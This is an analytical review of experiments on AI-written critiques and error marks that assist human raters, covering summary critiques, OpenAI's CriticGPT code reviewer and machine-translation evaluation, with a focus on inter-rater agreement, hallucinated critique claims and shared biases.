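Raters could agree completely that an answer was flawed but disagree about what was wrong with it. On a question about the Isle of Man Treasury, the misleading answer was the honest answer without its final sentence. Both unassisted raters gave 6 and both assisted raters gave 5. But one unassisted rater wanted a detail about registering traders clarified, while the other objected to a sentence about staff numbers. The two assisted raters' objections also differed.

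Raters who find the same flaw may still give different ratings. The misleading answer about Yafa said that soldiers had come for her mother, when they had come for her father. Both the assisted and the unassisted rater noticed the error. The unassisted rater called it major and gave the answer a 5. The assisted rater called it critical but gave the answer a 7, the score meant for a perfect answer, which may have been a slip.

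Saunders and colleagues could have measured agreement with the same number of raters by using only one kind of answer per question and assigning three raters to judge it with critiques and three without. Each answer would then have provided three pairs of raters in each condition, but each kind of answer would have received fewer ratings. They wanted instead to find out whether critiques help people notice flaws, so it made sense to spread raters across as many answers as possible.

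### Agreement on comparing critiques

The paper reports inter-rater agreement only for comparisons. Raters agreed about 75% of the time both on which of two answers was better and on which of two critiques was more helpful. That is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, and roughly the rate expected if each rater independently picked the better item 85% of the time.

Saunders and colleagues list the result among the limitations of their work, along with the observation that some of the assisted raters' criticisms were unimportant or nit-picky. Raters did not agree more about critiques than about answers, though one might expect them to if judging a critique is easier than judging the answer it concerns, as the case for critiques assumes.

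This is weaker evidence against the assumption than it may seem, because agreement on a comparison also depends on how similar the two items are. Raters ranked only the critiques they had already marked as helpful, and many of these made nearly the same point. At least four of eight critiques of a summary of Noël Oakeshott's life included the complaint that it did not name her children. Raters might often disagree on how to rank such similar critiques, even if they could easily tell a good critique from a bad one.

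The 75% figures probably come from routine quality checks, for which Saunders and colleagues generally gave 5% of tasks to ten raters each. The figures do not measure whether seeing critiques changed how much raters agreed about answers.

The paper reports no measure of intra-rater consistency either, though one published sample suggests it was not perfect. On a question about a story in which the week has an eighth day, a rater marked a critique as helpful when it said the answer "could mention the Transitioners", characters in the story. Apparently the same rater rejected a critique that said the answer "should mention the Transitioners". The rater may have thought mentioning them was optional, or may have decided differently the second time.

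### The abandoned experiment with groups of five

Before the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues tried a design that came closer to measuring consistency. Raters compared answers with or without critiques, and the researchers checked each rater's choice against the collective judgement of five unassisted people, which they treated as correct. They hoped to show that critiques made a single rater more accurate.

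Raters given human-written critiques matched the group significantly more often than unassisted raters did. The improvement from model-written critiques was small and within the margin of error. Assisted raters made their comparisons faster. The team gave up on the design because it needed far more effort and labelling to show an effect. The former colleague agrees in the commentary that the effects were small, and estimates that a clear result would have taken a huge amount of human time.

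The success of the human-written critiques suggests that the method could detect an effect and that the model's critiques were too weak to produce a clear one. In a separate test, raters found the model's critiques helpful substantially less often than human-written ones. A repeat with a current model might therefore turn out differently.

How often raters match a group is related to how often assisted raters agree with each other, though the two measures differ. Suppose critiques raise the share of comparisons on which a rater matches the group from 80% to 85%, and raters depart from the group independently. Two assisted raters would then agree on 74.5% of comparisons, up from 68% without critiques. The abandoned experiment thus tentatively supports the idea that good critiques make raters more consistent, at least when people write the critiques.

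However, the group is an unreliable standard if most of its members overlook the same flaw. In the main experiment, an unassisted rater found the intended flaw in 27% of misleading answers. If five such raters judged independently, a majority would find it in about 13%. An assisted rater who noticed the flaw would usually disagree with the group and so count as mistaken. The problem may have been milder in the comparison experiment, since a rater can prefer the better of two answers without identifying the other's flaw. But a critique that reveals a widely overlooked flaw would still look harmful.

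Saunders and colleagues warned that several of their measures of answer quality would be unreliable if raters missed flaws systematically instead of independently. They also speculated that labels in their data might be poor simply because raters were occasionally careless, which would matter little with enough data. Occasional carelessness seems unlikely to explain why raters missed 73% of the intended flaws, though the contractors had designed these to be hard to find. The main experiment collected only one unassisted rating per answer, so it could not show whether raters tended to miss the same flaws.

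### Critiques as a way to settle disagreements

Saunders and colleagues did not test whether critiques increase agreement among raters, but they suggested in their ideas for future research that critiques might be "a natural way to reconcile raters' disagreements". They noted that some raters may not recognize a slur or may miss a subtle implication, and a critique could point these out.

The proposal is most plausible when raters disagree because one of them lacks information. If two raters share a standard but only one knows that a word is a slur, an explanation should lead them to agree. But Saunders and colleagues also gave the example of people who differ over how much context a summary of current events should provide. Both raters could learn from a critique what context is missing and still disagree about whether the summary should include it.

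In their section on limitations, Saunders and colleagues similarly note that on more subjective tasks, where raters have different preferences, there may be no answer that every rater would find free of flaws, at least until someone decides how to resolve the differences. They suggest that a good critic could help with such tasks by saving raters the work of finding every flaw and letting each one rank the criticisms that matter most to them, which would make it easier to adapt a model to individual preferences. If critiques were used this way, ratings from different people might diverge more, and the divergence would be useful.

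Raters of topic-based summaries can disagree about facts and about how serious a flaw is. The passage settles whether soldiers came for Yafa's father or her mother, but the severity of an omission depends more on the rater. In one case, the model left its answer blank when asked about things that an article described as forbidden. The unassisted rater called this critical and gave the answer 2 out of 7. The assisted rater adopted a critique that listed some of the missing information, rated the omission medium in severity, and gave the answer 5. Both had noticed that the answer left out relevant information, but their ratings differed by three points.

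An experiment on the proposal would need to distinguish these cases, for example by recording whether each critique concerns a fact or a matter of emphasis before measuring agreement on each type. It would also need a harder task. *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), OpenAI's own summary of the work, notes that people understand topic-based summarization well and take only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. If the task required expert knowledge, more of the disagreement might come from missing information, and critiques might do more to reduce it.

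### What the released data can show

OpenAI released the data from the main experiment, including the critiques that raters saw, those they adopted or wrote, their ratings and the intended flaws. Researchers can use the data to compare an assisted and an unassisted rating of the same answer, and to check whether raters who saw a particular kind of critique were more likely to lower their scores.

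The data do not allow a direct estimate of agreement within either condition. When an assisted and an unassisted rater disagree, the critiques may have changed the assisted rater's judgement, or the two people may have disagreed anyway. Across the 30 answers to the ten sample questions printed in the paper, the assisted rater scored lower than the unassisted rater 17 times, higher eight times and the same five times. The two scores differed by an average of 1.5 points, but assisted scores were only about 0.5 points lower on average. A general lowering of scores therefore accounts for less than half of the difference between raters. The rest could reflect ordinary disagreement, or critiques that affected some ratings much more than others. The samples are not typical, because Saunders and colleagues chose them at random from questions on which assisted raters had adopted at least one critique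 for every kind of answer.

A rough estimate might be possible from questions where the misleading answer is a lightly edited copy of the honest one, as in five of the ten samples. For these questions, two unassisted raters judged almost the same text, as did two assisted raters, so an analyst could compare their comments on the parts the answers share. For example, both answers to a question about Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office made the unsupported claim that the office protects ordinary citizens. One unassisted rater objected to the claim and the other did not.

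The deliberate flaw would complicate such an analysis because it can lower a rating directly, and a rater who finds it may stop looking for other problems. The critic also wrote separate critiques for each answer, so two assisted raters would have seen different critiques. The method might show whether critiques change how often raters notice the same problem, but it would be a poor substitute for a second rating of each answer.

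No published reanalysis of the experiment appears to attempt this or any other estimate of agreement. *RL4F* (2023) also used topic-based summarization to train a model that writes critiques, but it evaluated the revised summaries by their similarity to other texts, without using raters. OpenAI's next major experiment, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), moved from summaries to code and measured agreement about the critiques themselves. For summaries, *UniSumEval* (2024) compared agreement between raters with and without AI help.

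## The CriticGPT experiments on code

Two years after the summarization experiments, OpenAI trained a new critic for a harder task, finding bugs in code written by ChatGPT. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al.) describes the work. The critic, CriticGPT, was a version of GPT-4 trained through reinforcement learning to write critiques that people rated highly. The model is long out of date, but the experiments produced more data on rater agreement than the 2022 work did. The data show how much raters agreed about the critiques, not whether they agreed more about the code when they had critiques to read.

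### Two sources of known bugs

McAleese and colleagues took almost all their questions and answers from the data that OpenAI collects to train ChatGPT, keeping answers in which at least half the lines were Python. They used these to build two test sets in which every answer had a known bug.

For one set, contractors edited ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug and then explained the bug as if they had found it in a code review. In the paper's illustration, ChatGPT writes a function that makes several separate empty lists. A contractor changes one line so that the function returns the same list several times, which means any later edit to one list changes all of them. Contractors also ran an existing critic on the altered code and were supposed to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not enforce this rule strictly, but the rule still made the bugs noticeably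 harder to find.

The other set consists of mistakes that ChatGPT made by itself and that a rater caught during ordinary labelling. These bugs are more realistic, but less severe on average and easier to spot. Because a rater had already caught every bug in it, the set cannot contain mistakes that raters always miss, and a critic might be most useful on those.

Each answer in either set came with a written description of its bug, which served as the reference flaw.

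### Judging four critiques at once

A CriticGPT critique is a series of comments, each attached to a quotation from the code. In one published example, a user wanted a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's function checked whether the file's path began with "/safedir". CriticGPT identified a real security hole, since files in a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass the check. It also flagged that the function opened files only for reading and that its error messages might reveal sensitive information. McAleese and colleagues say that CriticGPT overstated the severity of these other issues.

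Contractors saw four critiques of the same code side by side, without knowing who or what had written them. They answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question about the critique | Meaning of 1 | Meaning of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the reference bug? | Definitely missed it | Definitely included it |
| Did it miss any clear and severe problem? | Problems are missing | It mentions all of them |
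| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it compared with the others? | The worst | The best |

Contractors also explained their ratings in writing, and more experienced colleagues checked a random sample of each contractor's work (14% for the median contractor).

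The side-by-side format partly compensates for inconsistent ratings. McAleese and colleagues note that people rate more consistently within a comparison than across separate tasks. If one rater gives two critiques a 3 and a 5, and another gives them a 5 and a 7, they disagree on both scores but agree on which critique is better. The researchers therefore based their main results on which critique scored higher rather than on the scores themselves.

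The researchers also had to stop contractors from favouring their own work. While collecting training data, they asked each contractor who had inserted a bug to rate their own description of it alongside three model-written critiques. Contractors usually rated their own descriptions higher than independent raters did. In the final evaluation, nobody rated a critique they had written.

### Assistance through a pre-filled form

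To test whether CriticGPT helped people, the researchers had contractors review code with and without it. The reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used for training ChatGPT and reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each critique and could run the code and consult reference manuals.

Assisted reviewers opened a form that already contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, edit or delete each comment and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, but edited them or added new ones less often.

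Under this arrangement, a reviewer who does nothing submits the model's opinion. Two reviewers who start from the same comments may therefore produce similar critiques without having reached the same view independently. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study in which people labelled the attributes of speakers in several languages, avoided this problem by showing annotators the model's output only after they had made their own initial judgement. In a critique experiment, that order would let researchers measure how far two people agreed before and after reading a critique, whereas the pre-filled form records only the final version.

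Other contractors then compared the resulting critiques. These are the results for ChatGPT's natural mistakes:

| Comparison | How often contractors preferred the first | 69% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted reviewers over unassisted reviewers | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT alone over unassisted reviewers | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| CriticGPT alone over ChatGPT alone | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval covers about one standard error on either side of the estimate. A conventional 95% interval for the first result would run from about 56% to 65%, so the advantage of assistance is unlikely to be due to chance. But CriticGPT alone did at least as well against unassisted reviewers as assisted reviewers did.

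Reviewers who used the model filtered out some of its false and petty comments. The model's critiques contained many more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks than those of unassisted reviewers, and assisted reviewers' critiques fell in between. Assisted reviewers wrote much more comprehensive critiques than unassisted reviewers, but no more comprehensive than the model's. The researchers suggest that unassisted reviewers wrote less comprehensive critiques mainly because they made fewer comments, but also because some lacked the necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library.

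OpenAI's announcement *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports as its main result that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". It later explains that this is how often a second contractor, picked at random, preferred the assisted critique. One person's preference is an imprecise measure of performance. Suppose contractors pick the better of two critiques 75% of the time and their mistakes are otherwise unrelated. A preference rate of 60.4% would then mean that the assisted critique was better about 71% of the time, so disagreement between raters would understate the benefit. If contractors instead shared a taste for critiques with more comments, the preference rate could exaggerate it.

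### Completeness and false claims

A critic that lists more problems is more likely to mention the real bug, but also more likely to mention something false or trivial. McAleese and colleagues found throughout the project that the models that hallucinated bugs more often also caught more of the known ones. A developer who wants a critic to help raters has to choose, to some extent, between catching more bugs and raising fewer false or trivial problems.

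The researchers built a search method that makes the choice adjustable. The method, called Force Sampling Beam Search, begins by making the critic open a quotation, so that it has to select a passage of code and comment on it. The critic writes four versions. A reward model trained on contractors' overall ratings scores the versions, and the program keeps the best two. The critic then continues each of these in four different ways, again starting with a forced quotation. After four rounds there are 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

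reward model score + length modifier × number of quoted passages.

Suppose one hypothetical critique has two comments and a reward score of 3.0, and another has five comments and a score of 2.4. A length modifier of 0.1 for each comment brings the totals to 3.2 and 2.9, so the shorter critique is chosen. A modifier of 0.3 brings them to 3.6 and 3.9, so the longer one is chosen. Raising the modifier therefore produces longer critiques, which catch more bugs but contain more false claims, though the reward score still counts against comments that contractors would dislike.

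The researchers tested CriticGPT at four settings, where it quoted an average of two, three, four or five passages, and used the four-passage setting for most results. On ChatGPT's natural mistakes, people working with CriticGPT achieved a better combination of completeness and accuracy than CriticGPT alone did at any setting.

McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training a model like ChatGPT, because collecting new ratings and training a separate model at each setting was too expensive. They also did not test which setting would make raters most consistent, but a calculation suggests that long critiques may reduce agreement when the answer is sound. Suppose each rater has a 10% chance of accepting any one false comment as a reason to fail a sound answer, independently of other comments and other raters. With two false comments, a rater fails the answer 19%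 of the time and two raters agree 69% of the time. With five, a rater fails it 41% of the time and agreement drops to 52%.

On flawed answers, a longer critique may instead increase agreement if one of the extra comments points out a flaw that most raters then recognize. The best length for agreement depends on how many answers are flawed. The two test sets contained only code with known bugs, so the experiments could not measure how much harm longer critiques do on code without bugs.

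### How far contractors agreed about critiques

The appendix reports Krippendorff's alpha for four of the six questions, using the code with inserted bugs. Contractors agreed most on whether a critique had caught the reference bug. They agreed much less on whether it was comprehensive, contained a nitpick or hallucinated a problem. The paper shows the four values only as bars on a chart.

The question about the reference bug is easier because the contractor has a description of the bug and only needs to check whether the critique mentions it. To judge whether a critique is comprehensive, the contractor has to search the code for severe problems that the critique missed, and contractors who find different problems will give different answers.

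Whether a comment is hallucinated is a question of fact, but contractors may not know enough to answer it. For example, one CriticGPT comment on a piece of encryption code warned that the code imported a library under a name that could clash with an older, insecure library. Another warned that the code discarded a tag that protects messages against tampering. The paper notes that at least one comment on this code describes a hallucinated bug, but doesn't say which. To tell, a contractor would have to know how encryption tags work and how the library is packaged, or spend time looking this up. Low agreement about hallucinations is therefore probably due to missing knowledge in many cases, whereas disagreement about nitpicks is more likely to come from different standards.

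People who judge criticisms of research papers have the same difficulty. For *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), the researchers themselves labelled weaknesses that peer reviewers had alleged in papers. They agreed well on whether a weakness concerned novelty (alpha 0.78), but much less on whether it was valid (alpha 0.18).

McAleese and colleagues also measured how often two contractors who judged the same pair of critiques preferred the same one overall. The contractors often disagreed, especially about critiques of real ChatGPT code that had received a low rating but came with no description of a bug. They agreed significantly more often on code with inserted bugs.

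The researchers broke ties at random, which pulls these figures towards 50%. Two contractors who both consider a pair of critiques equally good are in agreement, but random tie-breaking counts them as disagreeing half the time. If at least one contractor gave a tie on 20% of pairs, and contractors agreed on 80% of the remaining pairs, the published figure would be 74%. Ties may also be more common when contractors have no reference bug to help them tell critiques apart, in which case some of the difference between the data sets would come from the tie-breaking.

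### What a reference flaw does for agreement

The comparison suggests that a description of a known flaw helps people agree, but it does not isolate the effect of the description. Inserted bugs were more severe than natural ones, so contractors may have found it easier to see which critique had caught something important. Contractors also answered a question about the reference bug before giving an overall rating, which may have led them to give that bug more weight. A cleaner test would show the same code and critiques to two groups of raters and give the description to only one group.

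Such a test would come close to showing whether critiques make raters agree. A description of a reference bug is itself a short critique, written by a person who knows the bug is real. If it helps contractors agree about other critiques, an accurate critique from a model might help raters agree about code. But a model's critique may be wrong, and the contractors here were choosing between critiques rather than rating the code.

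A reference flaw also ensures that raters are judging the same flaw. Without one, they can agree that something is wrong while having different problems in mind. For *How2Everything* (2026), annotators looked for critical failures in step-by-step instructions. Their agreement was poor at first (an alpha of 0.27). After revising the task several times, the researchers found that annotators agreed less on where the first failure occurred (an alpha of 0.31) than on whether there was a failure at all. They therefore reduced the annotations to a yes-or-no label, which is more consistent but hides disagreements about what the failure is.

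Contractors who know the reference flaw may undervalue a critique that misses it but finds an equally serious bug. Reference flaws also exist only where somebody has already found or inserted a flaw, so raters can't use them when they judge new answers. They are most useful for training a critic or testing raters.

### Low agreement and the critic's own training

CriticGPT learned from the same kind of comparisons that contractors disagreed about. McAleese and colleagues trained some versions only on critiques of code without inserted bugs. These versions performed so badly in automatic tests, with GPT-4 in place of the human raters, that the researchers did not report human evaluations of them. They suspect that contractors' lower agreement on this code led to a worse reward model and therefore a worse critic.

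This explanation is plausible, because a reward model cannot learn much from comparisons on which people disagree. But the researchers did not test it separately, and there are at least two other possible causes. Many unmodified answers contain no severe problem, so a critic trained on them has fewer chances to learn what one looks like. The versions trained on unmodified code may also have had less data. Judging by the token counts in the appendix, the full training set had about 7,300 answers with inserted bugs and 5,700 without, so leaving out the first group would remove more than half of the answers. To test the role of agreement, the researchers could have trained two critics on equal numbers of comparisons from the same code, one on comparisons where contractors agreed and the other on comparisons where they disagreed.

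### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

One experiment in the paper comes closer to a repeat rating of the same answer, although a different person gave the second rating. McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique many ChatGPT answers, most of them not code, that one contractor had rated "flawless". Where a critique described a possible problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said that the critique had identified a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate replication without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of answers that a first contractor had called flawless.

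The 6% and 24% rates come from different groups of answers, so they don't show that critiques make a second rater four times as likely to overturn a first rating. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT claimed a problem, while the replication had no such filter. Suppose CriticGPT claimed a problem in a quarter of all the "flawless" answers, including every answer that an unassisted second rater would have marked down. Unassisted raters would then also have marked down 24% of the selected answers (6% divided by a quarter), and reading the critiques would have made no difference. If the selection had nothing to do with what unassisted raters notice, the whole difference between 6% and 24% would be due to the critiques. The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes. The researchers could have narrowed it down by giving some of the selected answers to second raters without the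 critiques.

The contractors in the two groups also had different tasks. Those with critiques said whether the critique had found a serious problem, which directed their attention to a particular complaint, while those without critiques rated the answer again. Nobody reports having checked whether the complaints behind the 24% were right. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that trainers sometimes make labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated problems, but does not say how often.

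In the other 76% of cases, contractors read a critique that claimed a problem but did not report that it substantially lowered the rating, so they did not simply follow the critic. They may have thought the problem was false, or real but minor.

The result is weak evidence about how often assisted raters would agree with each other. The first contractor had not seen a critique, and neither this paper nor the one on summarization compares two assisted ratings of the same answer.

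### A null result on competition code

In most of the experiments, McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs leads to better ratings. They tested this directly on problems from programming competitions, where automatic tests show whether a solution works. Contractors saw one solution that passed and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Some also saw a model-written critique of each solution.

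Contractors were much less accurate on harder problems, and those with critiques did only slightly better than those without, by a margin that could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that they gave the critic too difficult a task. They had to sample many solutions from ChatGPT to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, but they sampled only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early version that didn't use the search method. With a stronger critic or more computing power, the result might have been different.

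This experiment was well suited to studying agreement because people judged the solutions themselves, with and without critiques, and the correct answer was known. But the paper reports only accuracy, and shared critiques can raise agreement without making raters more accurate.

### The risk of consistent bias

McAleese and colleagues say that critics may remove some human biases but could also introduce new ones, and that "new consistent biases in labels may degrade RLHF performance".

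The paper contains evidence that CriticGPT had consistent blind spots, but not that raters adopted them. The version without the search method did better relative to ordinary ChatGPT on inserted bugs than on natural ones. The researchers explain that it had learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among inserted bugs. Raters who relied on this critic would all tend to miss those kinds of error.

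The researchers wanted to test whether such biases do harm by training one model on ratings from assisted contractors and another on ratings from unassisted contractors, then comparing the code each model wrote, but they judged this too expensive. Their tests also used short code and did not cover bugs spread across many lines, which a critic can't point out by quoting a single passage. Raters might disagree even about what a critique of such a bug means.

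### Later critics at OpenAI

When OpenAI announced CriticGPT in June 2024, it said it was beginning to add similar models to the process by which people rate ChatGPT's answers. Its later work on critics for code, however, was aimed at software developers. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) describe a reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. They say that CriticGPT influenced their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". The newer reviewer can read the whole codebase that a change belongs to and run programs to check suspected problems. A GPT-5 model found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it had these abilities.

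The team also made a different choice between completeness and false claims. They accepted that the reviewer would miss somewhat more bugs in return for comments that developers could trust. In their formula, the value of a comment is

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment has an 80% chance of being right, takes 10 minutes to check and wastes another 5 minutes if it is wrong. If a correct comment would save an hour's work, its expected value is 48 − 10 − 1 = 37 minutes. If it is about style and would save only 5 minutes, its expected value is 4 − 10 − 1 = −7 minutes. A nitpick can therefore be worse than no comment even when it is probably right. Leaving out nitpicks might also remove one cause of disagreement between raters, but the team did not test this.

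Trębacz and colleagues also don't report how often human evaluators agreed with each other. Instead, they counted how often developers changed their code after the reviewer commented on it, which happened in 52.7% of cases. Many comments were therefore useful enough to act on, but each decision came from the developer whose code was under review, so the figure doesn't show whether a second developer would have done the same. The rate was lower for changes written entirely by Codex (46%) than for changes written by people (53%). The comments on Codex's code may have been less useful, or people may be less inclined to revise code they did not write.

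In a November 2025 talk, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz explained why the team did not want to rely on outside evaluators alone. OpenAI had hired very experienced engineers to judge the reviewer's comments, but the engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code was not their own. Trębacz had the same trouble even with her own code. Several times she thought a comment was wrong and discovered it was right only after an hour of close study.

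Experiences like hers suggest that a rater's verdict on a critique can depend heavily on how long they spend checking it. If raters have only a few minutes for each critique, high agreement may mean only that they share a first impression. An experiment could test this by having raters judge the same critiques twice, once quickly and once after a thorough check.

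## Experiments that compared agreement with and without AI help

Researchers in machine translation have done the most to measure how AI help affects agreement between raters, although *UniSumEval* made a similar comparison for summaries. Agreement matters to them because the Conference on Machine Translation ranks competing systems every year by human ratings, and noisy ratings make it hard to separate systems of similar quality.

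The AI help in these experiments is a set of highlighted errors, not a written critique. A highlight shows where a flaw may be and how serious it is, but not why it is a flaw. Raters therefore see no persuasive explanation when a highlight is wrong, but they also learn less from a correct highlight than they would from a good critique. Otherwise the two are alike, since both direct raters to particular faults and can be wrong.

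### Translations with errors already marked

Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tested AI help on 13 German translations of the same English texts, 12 by machines and one by people. Each translation had 207 segments, averaging 18 words. In the ordinary procedure, Error Span Annotation (ESA), a rater highlights every error in a segment, labels each one minor or major, and then scores the segment from 0 to 100. In the assisted version, ESA-AI, an AI highlights suspected errors before the rater opens the segment. The rater can delete, move or relabel these marks and add others, then scores the segment without seeing a suggested score from the AI.

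The marks came from GEMBA, a program that prompts GPT-4 to list the errors in a translation. It tends to mark too many errors rather than too few, because raters can delete a false mark faster than they can search a whole text for a missing one.

The team hired 21 professional translators, ran the assisted evaluation twice with different people, and asked roughly 30% of the raters to redo their work two months later. This let the team measure both agreement between raters and raters' consistency with their own earlier work.

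| Correlation between two sets of scores | Without AI marks | With AI marks |
|---|---|---|
| Different raters, scores they gave directly | 0.376 | 0.533 |
| Same rater twice, scores they gave directly | 0.222 | 0.486 |
| Different raters, scores calculated from the marks | 0.327 | 0.671 |
| Same rater twice, scores calculated from the marks | 0.282 | 0.689 |

These are Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two sets of scores rank the segments. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. They ignore differences in level, so a rater who always gives ten points less than a colleague still has a correlation of 1 with that colleague. The figures therefore don't measure whether AI marks bring harsh and lenient raters closer together.

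The calculated scores subtract one point for each minor error and five for each major one. Their correlations are weak evidence about people's judgement, because two raters who left GEMBA's marks untouched would produce identical scores. Zouhar and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the scores that raters gave directly.

Without assistance, the correlation between repeated ratings by the same rater was surprisingly low, at 0.222, compared with 0.376 between different raters. People usually agree with themselves more than with others because they apply the same standards both times. Only some of the raters repeated their work, so chance may have played a part. The marks probably made raters more consistent with themselves, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

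The AI's marks saved little time per segment. Raters averaged 52 seconds with them and 58 without. Zouhar and colleagues emphasize that the time per marked error fell by more than half, from 71 seconds to 31, but the lower figure includes errors that the AI had already highlighted. Assisted raters ended up with 1.63 marks per segment, compared with 0.45 for unassisted raters, and GEMBA had supplied 1.51 before they started.

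Skipping the segments in which GEMBA found no errors might save more. These made up about 24% of segments, and raters added no errors to nearly 90% of them. When the team gave all of these segments full marks without using the human ratings, only one pair of translation systems changed order. But if raters skipped these segments, nobody would look for errors that GEMBA had missed.

### Checks on inattentive raters

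Assisted raters edited the AI's marks as often at the end of the task as at the beginning, so they did not grow more willing to accept them. They could still have been too willing from the start. To test this, the researchers inserted nonsense into some translations and left it unmarked. For example, a sentence about a postponed meeting ended with "squirrels are never". Twelve percent of segments contained such an error, and each rater also saw the intact version of those segments.

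Raters with AI marks highlighted the nonsense 71% of the time, compared with 56% for raters without them. But they scored the damaged version below the intact one only 76% of the time, compared with 86% for raters without AI marks. The researchers averaged these two checks with a third, based on the number of marks, and report an overall pass rate of 69% with AI marks and 65% without. The overall rate was higher with AI marks even though raters did worse on the scoring check, which matters most for ranking systems because the rankings use the scores.

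Raters also became warier of the AI after seeing it miss something obvious. They accepted 84% of its marks in the document just before a planted error and 73% in the document just after it. If raters come across the AI's worst mistakes at different times, their trust in it will vary, which could cause disagreement.

### Whether shared marks explain the agreement

Zouhar and colleagues judged accuracy by comparing their ratings with annotations that experts had made independently for the conference. The ranking of translation systems matched the experts' ranking about equally well with and without AI marks. On individual segments, scores given with AI marks were somewhat closer to the experts' judgements. This may be partly because GEMBA prompts GPT-4 to use the same error categories as the experts. Agreement clearly rose with AI marks, but the evidence for greater accuracy is weak.

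The researchers attribute the higher agreement to "unified priming", meaning that all raters had the same errors in mind when they chose a score. They deny that raters blindly accepted the AI's opinion, since people gave the scores themselves. But a person can choose a score freely and still rely on the AI's marks. The average score was 76.7 with AI marks and 81.8 without, which suggests that the additional marks made raters more critical.

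A small influence from the marks would be enough to produce most or all of the observed rise in agreement, whether or not the marks are right. Suppose the marks push all raters' scores for a segment up or down by the same amount, regardless of what the raters would otherwise have thought. If these pushes account for a quarter of the variation in scores, the correlation between raters rises from 0.376 to 0.75 × 0.376 + 0.25, or 0.53, which is the observed value. The correlation for the same rater scoring twice would rise from 0.222 to 0.42, most of the way to the observed 0.486.

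Raters may also have picked up a bias from the AI. A translation system based on GPT-4 ranked first both in the assisted ratings and according to GEMBA, which uses GPT-4 to find errors. Zouhar and colleagues list this as a weakness of their method and suggest using two different models to produce the error marks. The GPT-4 system may have been the best, but it would also have ranked first if GPT-4 overlooked its own kind of mistake, and raters who saw the same marks would have agreed on that ranking.

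Differences between the groups of raters may also have exaggerated the effect. The unassisted ratings appear to come from an earlier experiment by the same research group, since the error count and average score are identical to those of one evaluation in *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024). *Error Span Annotation* ran its evaluation twice, once with eight bilingual annotators and once with ten translators from a different vendor. The first group marked 0.45 errors per segment and the second marked 1.00. If the correlation of 0.376 compares these two groups, it may be low partly because they approached the task differently. Randomly assigning raters from one pool to work with or without AI marks would remove this problem.

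### Marks from two different systems

If raters agree more only because they see the same error marks, the effect should shrink when they see different ones. A Google experiment reported in *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this. Professional translators reviewed and edited existing error marks on Chinese–English and English–German news translations. Some marks were the rater's own, some were a colleague's and some came from an AI, and the raters were not told which. When two raters started from AI marks on the same translation, one saw marks from a version of GEMBA and the other from a fine-tuned Gemini model.

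The table gives two measures of agreement. Overlap compares the characters that two raters highlighted, with half credit if they disagreed about severity. Ranking agreement is how often two raters agreed on whether one translation was better than, worse than or equal to another.

| What the two raters started from | Overlap, Chinese–English | Overlap, English–German | Ranking, Chinese–English | Ranking, English–German |
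|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from unmarked text | 0.315 | 0.353 | 0.511 | 0.574 |
| One from AI marks, the other from unmarked text | 0.330 or 0.352 | 0.383 or 0.411 | 0.510 or 0.530 | 0.598 or 0.619 |
| Both from AI marks, by different systems | 0.380 | 0.422 | 0.546 | 0.631 |
| One from their own marks, the other from a colleague's | 0.348 | 0.412 | 0.553 | 0.641 |

The second row has two values in each column because either member of the pair could be the one with AI marks.

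Agreement was higher when both raters had AI marks, even though the marks came from different systems. The two systems may still have made some of the same mistakes, which could have raised agreement. The second row is better evidence against this explanation because one rater in each pair had seen no AI marks. In seven of the eight comparisons, this rater agreed more with a colleague who had AI marks than with one who had none. If the AI had mostly led raters to accept false errors, they should have agreed less with colleagues who saw no AI marks.

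However, raters who worked with AI marks had already annotated the same translations from scratch. The last row suggests that this second look matters a lot, because raters who reviewed human marks, either their own or a colleague's, agreed about as often as raters who reviewed AI marks. No raters had AI marks on their first look, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of AI marks from the effect of a second look.

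Raters mostly used the second look to find errors they had missed. Those who reviewed their own marks left more than 80% of them unchanged and added new marks equal to 30% to 41% of the original number. These figures also roughly measure intra-rater consistency. Experienced professionals seldom withdraw a mark but often overlook errors, and two raters who overlook different errors will disagree.

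The AI marks also had less influence here than in the ESA-AI experiment. Raters kept slightly under half of them unchanged, deleted about a quarter, and added roughly twice as many marks as the AI had supplied, so only about three in ten of the final marks started with the AI. Working from scratch, these raters found 2.7 times as many errors as the automatic systems. In the ESA-AI experiment, by contrast, GEMBA marked more than three times as many errors as the unassisted raters. Shared AI marks are more likely to dominate when raters would have marked few errors on their own.

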